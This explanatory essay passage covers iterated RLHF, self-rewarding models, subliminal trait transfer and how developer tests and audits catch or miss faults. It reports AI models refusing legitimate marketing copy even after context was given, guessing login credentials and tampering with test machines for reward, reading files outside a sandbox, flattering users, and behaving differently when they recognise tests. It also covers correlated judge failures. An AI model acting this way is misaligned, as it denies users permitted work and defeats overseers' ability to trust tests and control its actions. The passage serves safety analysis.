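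Developers could look for this problem by checking whether a model's answers to a prompt fall into two groups with different rewards. Hahm and colleagues tried this, but only 44 per cent of the prompts they flagged contained the trigger, and they missed 44 per cent of the prompts that contained it. They also leave open whether such a link between quality and bias arises in ordinary training. It might if, for example, a model's best-informed answers were also its most confident.

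### Retraining the reward model between rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides stronger evidence of damping. Developers often collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses because the old reward model was trained on few responses like them. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the old reward model, the new comparisons include responses that exploit it, and a labeller who recognises the error can rate them lower.

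The team ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. As in the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, a much larger "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, took the place of human raters. It labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in each round. The team varied what it carried over from earlier rounds:

| Carried over | Options | What worked best |
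|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a sample from every round, or everything | Everything |
| Reward models | Latest only, an average of their scores or weights, or the lowest score | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Latest policy, a blend of old and new, or the original model | The original model |

When each round used all the data and started afresh, overoptimisation decreased from round to round, as the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies kept positive scores. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. The distributions of the two sets of scores also moved apart again whenever a policy moved far from its starting point.

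When trained on all the data, the last reward model has four times as many labels as the first, and larger datasets reduce overoptimisation by themselves. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round model. They had the same amount of data as that model, so the improvement probably came from labels on the current policy's responses.

The starting policy mattered as much as the labels. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new labels. Long training had made its responses less varied, which left little for further training to select from. Blending old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

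As in 2022, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment shows only that fresh labels can reduce errors that enter after the labelling stage. A preference shared by the labellers, such as one for blunt claims, would still add to $u$ in every round.

### Models that score their own responses

In self-rewarding training, the current model writes the responses and labels them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of five. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for direct preference optimisation. The model trained on these pairs wrote and judged the responses in the next round.

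With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model beat its predecessor on 55.5 per cent of prompts after one round of self-judging and lost on 11.7 per cent, with ties on the rest. After another round, it won 47.7 per cent and lost 12.5 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also report that the scores it gave came to agree better with human rankings. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes this as the hope behind the method, since a better judge should produce better preference data, and so a better judge in the next round.

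The gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew. They expected the effect to saturate. Two rounds of self-judging are too few to show whether small errors in the judge would accumulate. *CREAM* (2024) reports that in models with about 7 billion parameters, the gains may fade after several rounds, and suggests that accumulated bias in the scores is the cause. Its remedy gives more weight to rankings that stay consistent between rounds. This should remove unstable judgments, but it would miss a bias shared by every version of the model, because that bias would be consistent between rounds.

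*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of the starting model's lack of confidence shrinks exponentially over the rounds. This does not by itself show that $g$ is below 1. In the paper's analysis, the reward is the log-probability the model already assigns to a response, and a round fails when the trained model gives its own most probable response a probability of one half or less.

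The exact solution of their objective raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\tau = 1$, each round doubles the log-odds between any two responses, so $g$ is 2 for the gap between them. If the model initially favours the blunt claim by 1.1 to 1, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 after one round and 21 to 1 after five. The model becomes more certain of the response it initially favoured, but the reward doesn't depend on whether that response is correct.

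A judge that reads and assesses a response can do better than this, provided the model recognises good work more easily than it produces it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, point out that self-improvement depends on this gap between recognising and producing good work. They also warn that a model can pass a consistency test in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. To prevent this, they suggest combining consistency training with ordinary feedback that rewards helpful and specific answers. They cite experiments in which consistency training increased sycophancy.

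Wang and colleagues expect judges and policies to converge on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. In the owner's case, a judge might not penalize the blunt claim, even though it misleads readers. Training would then make such claims more common, and a new judge built from that policy would be even less likely to penalize them. The judge and the policy would agree more with every round, so a developer who tracked only their agreement would think the model was steadily improving. The self-rewarding experiments did not test this directly, because they measured general quality rather than a particular blind spot.

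### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. If the same is true of other traits, removing every exaggerated claim from a model's synthetic documents may not stop its successor from learning to exaggerate.

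Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that teacher and student needed a common base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models whose training histories they could compare. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student was more likely to name the target animal than any student in the control group.

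| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a shared base is not necessary, but it makes transfer through sampled numbers far stronger. A shared base made no consistent difference in a second method, where the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even when the text mentions no animals, and Tang and colleagues found that leaving those names out of the calculation sharply reduced transfer.

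Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA can't be essential. Context also matters. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student chose wolves 9 per cent of the time before training. After training, it chose them about 50 per cent of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and 13 per cent when they removed the prompt.

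Testing students only for their teacher's trait may also miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up similar traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's trait.

In these experiments, the student learns from a teacher's text or word probabilities. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's scores are enough to pass on a preference. Their students, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. A judge built from the same base model, but with a preference for one animal, scored each list. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of the 46 combinations they tested, the student's preference moved measurably towards its judge's. In two combinations, they removed only the part of the score that differed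 between the judges, and the transfer disappeared.

The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers shifted some students' preferences too, but the choices implied by the students' scores moved by at most one percentage point. In some cases, the underlying preference moved away from the judge's. The judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, which conveys more detail than the mark out of five or the A-or-B verdict that many pipelines use.

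Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations with a judge from another model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges. These judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but they favoured different lists. Raising the probability of those lists did not move the student's preference in the same direction. A developer can reduce this kind of transfer by choosing an unrelated judge, although such a judge would still pass on any bias that most language models share.

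### What makes a loop settle

Labels from outside the loop lower $g$, but a small share of them may stop the divergence from growing without limit and still leave it too high. Suppose that a model's own labels would give $g = 1.1$, that new human labels pass on none of the inherited divergence, and that training averages the two in proportion to their numbers. With 10 per cent human labels, $g$ falls to 0.99 and the divergence settles at 100 times $u$. With 30 per cent, $g$ falls to 0.77 and the divergence settles at about 4.3 times $u$.

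Such labels help only if the compared responses differ in the relevant way. The two experiments with repeated RLHF differ mainly in this respect. Wolf and colleagues' labeller could mark down responses that exploited the reward model, whereas Hahm and colleagues' policy soon put the keyword in nearly every answer, leaving few without it to compare. A developer who suspects a fault of this kind could have a different model, or a person, write some of the candidates. For the software owner's request, that would mean including a short, accurate sentence among the candidates, even if the current policy would never write one.

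Restarting from an earlier model keeps a policy's behaviors from passing directly into the next round, but old preference data can bring them back. Keeping all the data worked best for Wolf and colleagues because the labels were reliable, but in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the retained pairs preserved the false association. The better choice depends on whether the developer has more reason to distrust the old policy or the old labels.

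Stronger judges may help by reading the written principles more accurately, which would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that smaller judges led to worse policies. More accurate reading mainly lowers $u$, because it prevents new mistakes. It lowers $g$ only if the judge also detects faults that it inherited. Epoch AI's finding that recent models preferred their own output to better human work is a reason to doubt that it will.

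A developer can estimate $g$ for a trait without knowing how much of that trait is intended. Suppose one version of a model overstates 30 per cent of its claims and another overstates 10 per cent. Both go through the same round of training, in which each version writes and judges its own responses. If they end at 22 and 12 per cent, the gap between them has halved, so $g$ is about 0.5. The new divergence $u$ cancels out as long as the round adds the same amount to both. Someone still has to decide which claims are overstated, and how many the developer would accept, to find $u$ and therefore the level at which the loop will settle.

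## Checks on the finished model and corrections sent back up the chain

Developers can also judge a trained model by its behaviour and change whichever earlier stage caused a problem. In principle, one good check at the end could limit divergence at every stage before it.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with an example from business. A company's management wants profit, so it gives the sales department a revenue target. The department judges its staff by how many phone calls they make. Either proxy can fail, because the department can inflate its revenue with an accounting trick and staff can fit in more calls by hurrying potential customers.

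Both failures reduce profit, and a company that loses enough profit goes bankrupt. Management therefore has a reason to stop the accounting trick. Once it does, the department needs real revenue, so its managers have a reason to care what happens on the calls. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which a constraint at the top of a nested system limits proxy failure at every level below. They still expect some pressure towards failure at each level.

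The constraint in this example is market selection. It acts on the whole firm and depends on money from customers, which a department can't produce by changing its accounts. It can also remove a failing firm without anyone finding out which target was at fault. But the constraint can be loose, and a firm with a popular product could survive for years with a useless target for calls.

### What could play the market's part

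The market is one possible check, since users can leave a chatbot they dislike. But it favours whatever users will pay for, and John and colleagues list profit as an imperfect proxy for prosperity and well-being. They also describe cases where a higher level benefits from failure at a lower one, as when fast-food companies profit from food that disrupts signals between the gut and the brain. A chatbot company could similarly profit from flattery that kept users coming back.

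Correcting a problem can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own, no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. A developer that made its chatbot less flattering might likewise lose users to a competitor that did not.

Developers can instead test a model against its written principles, or withdraw it when users complain. Tests can catch problems before release, but they are proxies too. Complaints arrive after the harm, and only from people who notice it. A visitor misled by the 30 per cent claim on the software firm's website would probably not know that a chatbot wrote it, so the chatbot's developer would never hear about the error.

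### Testing a model against its own document

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals contain 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe wrote the prompts and rubrics with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and the rubric. A response passes if its median score is 6 or 7.

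People also labelled invented responses as compliant or non-compliant, and the team checked whether each rubric led to the same verdict. When it didn't, they looked for a mistake in the rubric, the grader or the human label. This step brings in judgments from people who know what OpenAI meant. Guo and Wolfe add that the rubrics can show where a model interprets the Spec as intended without help.

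The resulting scores are coarse. With fewer than three prompts per clause, a model that always broke one clause would lose only about 0.4 percentage points on average. The prompts cover simple, everyday text conversations, with no attempts to trick the model, and the overall score doesn't weight clauses by importance. Guo and Wolfe therefore advise readers to compare models within each section of the Spec and not to take the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded the test, had the highest overall score, 89 per cent. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent, but each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the gap is not clear evidence that the grader favoured its own responses.

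Anthropic publishes a similar test in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic picked 40 areas where a model following the constitution would act differently from a generally well-behaved one. An investigator model then built scenarios in which the tested model had to choose between the two behaviours. The investigator could play the user, make up tool results, and go back to try another line of conversation. This produced about 1,000 transcripts for each model tested.

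A version of Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual training against harmful requests scored every transcript on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. For each dimension, it received the relevant text from the constitution and brief guidance on applying it. Mythos Preview beat three earlier Claude models on eight dimensions, including the overall spirit of the constitution, and matched the best of them on the other seven.

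A score of 0 can mean that the model's response was unremarkable or that the situation never arose. *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary of the results, gives average scores between −0.09 and 0.13 for obeying the constitution's absolute prohibitions. The summary interprets these near-zero scores as a sign of well-established behaviour, but they could also mean that few conversations tested the prohibitions.

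The worst transcripts were more informative than the averages. In these, Mythos Preview was most often too cautious. For example, it refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product. In such cases it usually kept refusing after the user explained the context. This is the opposite of the software owner's problem, and a test that looked only for overstated claims would have missed it.

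Outsiders can also run such tests. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set a minimum standard they call three-way consistency, under which a company's model should satisfy the company's own document when the company's own model is the judge. They had GPT-4.1 write prompts for each statement in three documents and kept 20 per statement (2,360 in all), chosen to draw out both good and bad responses.

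| Company | Document | Statements | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its 2023 constitution | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 Model Spec | 46 | 75.9% |
| Google | 2022 rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot | 23 | 64% |

The differences between companies are hard to interpret. Google had written its rules for a much earlier system, and GPT-4.1 had both answered and judged the questions while the team searched for prompts, so their difficulty may reflect that model's weaknesses. A low score can come from the document, the model or the judge. The score can also be high despite an error, because a model that misreads a statement when answering may misread it the same way when judging.

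Under one statement in the Model Spec, models were to help prevent imminent harm by giving generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges applied the wording of the statement too literally, since the models had followed its spirit. If a developer used those verdicts as a reward, training would discourage the model from giving instructions that could save a life.

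### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that passed the company's tests even though it made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

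Individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering response one point below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering response trails by 0.4 points. Moving a tenth of the total weight to the thumbs signal narrows the gap to 0.1 points, and doing so again puts the flattering response 0.2 points ahead. With a penalty weight of $\tau = 0.1$, exact training would multiply the odds of flattery by 0.37 after one change and by 7.4 after both.

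Before launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

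The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

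The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the fault lay further down the chain. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' preferences between responses, which are close to the signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. People's taste for agreement, a known bias in raters' judgments, could therefore influence both the training and the test. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

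The episode only partly supports the idea of a proxy cascade. A constraint at the top worked within days, but the closest thing to market selection, the A/B test, had favoured the faulty model. To reverse the decision, people at OpenAI had to compare the model's behaviour with what they wanted from it.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback.

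### How a correction travels down again

Restoring an old model removes a fault but doesn't repair the process that produced it. To prevent the fault from returning, the developer has to find the stage where it entered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes such a search. During training, staff noticed that some computer tasks showed a login screen but supplied no password. The model could earn a reward by guessing one.

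Anthropic then built a separate test with login screens and found that all its production models tried to get credentials in every run. In about 20 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tampered more seriously with the test computer. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded such exploits or left room for them. Anthropic had originally checked the environments with older models that were too weak to find some of the exploits. It removed the affected environments from future training runs and added new ones that discourage exploits.

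This correction applied to later models, but Mythos 5.1 was released with the habit. The constitution stayed the same because the training tasks were at fault. Rewriting the principles is the right correction when the text is wrong or unclear, as with the disputes over whether factual accuracy covers omissions. The new wording then has to pass through every link in the chain again, from the guidelines to the policy, and the tests have to change to match.

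Old labels can slow a correction. Suppose OpenAI added a rule that advertising copy must not turn a small pilot into a general claim. Its preference data might contain 200 relevant pairs, with the general claim preferred over the accurate one in 70 per cent of them. If raters follow the new rule 95 per cent of the time, the developer would need about 90 new pairs just to make the two responses equally preferred across the combined data, and about 670 to raise the accurate claim's share to 80 per cent. Discarding the 200 old pairs would raise that share to 95 per cent immediately, but someone would have to find them first. With an AI judge, the developer can revise the prompt and relabel all the pairs, provided the judge interprets the new rule as intended.

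A developer also has to decide whether to change the model or the document. Askell and colleagues treat the constitution as the final authority, which is a sensible default when a rater or reward model has made a mistake. In the CPR case, however, the models behaved better than the wording required, so the wording should change. Developers can therefore also use failed tests to find bad sentences in the document.

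Repeated correction can lead to what John and colleagues call a proxy treadmill, in which each new measure leads to new ways of satisfying it and the measures grow more elaborate. A launch test for sycophancy can fall into the same pattern. Suppose one candidate model in 20 is not sycophantic, and the test passes every such model and a tenth of the sycophantic ones. About two-thirds of the models that pass will be sycophantic. If the team keeps adjusting its training until a model passes, it may find a form of flattery that the test does not detect.

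### How independent the checks are

Several weak checks can be very effective together if they fail in different situations. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail in only one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with just one of them.

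Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques, including RLHF and RLAIF, and tentatively concluded that they share many causes of failure. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety tests, but the arithmetic applies to tests as well. If two checks miss faults at rates $p$ and $q$, and their misses correlate at $\phi$, the share of faults that gets past both is

$$pq + \phi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

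Suppose a developer's first check is an AI judge that misses 10 per cent of faults. The correlations below are only illustrative:

| Second check | Misses by itself | Correlation with first check | Faults that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closely related AI judge | 10% | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| An AI judge from another company | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| People trying out the model | 40% | 0 | 4.0% |

The people miss four times as many faults as the related judge, yet adding them leaves about half as many faults undetected. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail differently over more reliable ones that fail together.

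Adherence tests are closely tied to training. In Anthropic's pipeline, Claude ranks responses using the constitution, and in the April test another Claude model scored behaviour using text from the same document. Anthropic describes the test's graders as concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal. A Claude model that treated "might add a caveat" as a general rule could favour responses with unnecessary caveats in training and then score them highly in the test.

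Anthropic tests its judges for self-preference by showing them transcripts from a weaker model and varying whether the prompt attributes them to Claude. Opus 4.6, the grader in the adherence test, favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In September, Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to be slightly more lenient when told that Claude was the author. This test measures favouritism towards a name, so it would not detect a shared misreading.

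Using judges from other companies may help less than it seems, because AI judges often agree for reasons other than accuracy. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, averaging the verdicts of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave much the same scores as using each company's own judge. The average score for the statement about imminent harm was still low, so the panel of three did not correct the literal reading.

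Anthropic tries to keep its alignment tests separate from training. For the September card, it avoided reusing tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training, except where it clearly marked them. Its main audit ran about 4,100 investigations per model and included a score for violating the letter or spirit of the constitution. But Mythos 5 was the judge, and both it and a variant of it were investigators. The company also lists gaps in the audit's coverage, including very long tasks, work with several AI agents, and languages other than English.

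An external partner caught a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed in two successive models. The partner gave Fable 5.1 a coding task in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a compiler to read files outside the sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as minor.

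Tests can also share a weakness if models recognise them as tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Researchers examined the model's internal activity during the behavioural audit. A judge concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

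Audits could underestimate misbehaviour by enough to matter if a model recognises some situations as tests. If a model misbehaved in 2 per cent of situations it classified as real and 0.5 per cent of those it classified as tests, an audit in which it classified 43 per cent of situations as tests would find a misbehaviour rate of about 1.4 per cent. Adding more simulated tests would not correct this underestimate, but monitoring real use might.

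### From a tested model to a deployed system

Even a perfect test of a model leaves out much of what users encounter. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is everything built around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and $C$ is the context, including its users and whoever oversees it. In their example, two clinics use the same model. One passes on its first answer to a question about a drug interaction, while the other requires the model to ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies first. The two systems behave differently, and no test of $M$ alone could tell them apart.

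To see how much the surrounding system matters, the team analysed 180 transcripts from three models used with four setups. Instructions to help users check answers raised one model's score on this measure to the maximum, but had no measurable effect on another's. A developer therefore can't assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with its successor. None of the 16 benchmarks the team examined measured whether a model helps users check its answers. For the software owner, such help might be a short note that the 30 per cent figure comes from only three customers.

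Unlike Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 has a safeguard that passes some sensitive requests to older models. In the audit in Anthropic's September results, Fable with this safeguard scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. By contrast, safety instructions in the system prompt on Claude's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

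These findings give a developer more reason to doubt a good score than a bad one. A model that overstates claims in a simple test may well do so in products too, but a model that passes may still overstate them once it has a user's past conversations in memory. OpenAI found that such memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases. Testing the complete product reduces this uncertainty, although the developer still has to guess how people will use it and who else will read the results.
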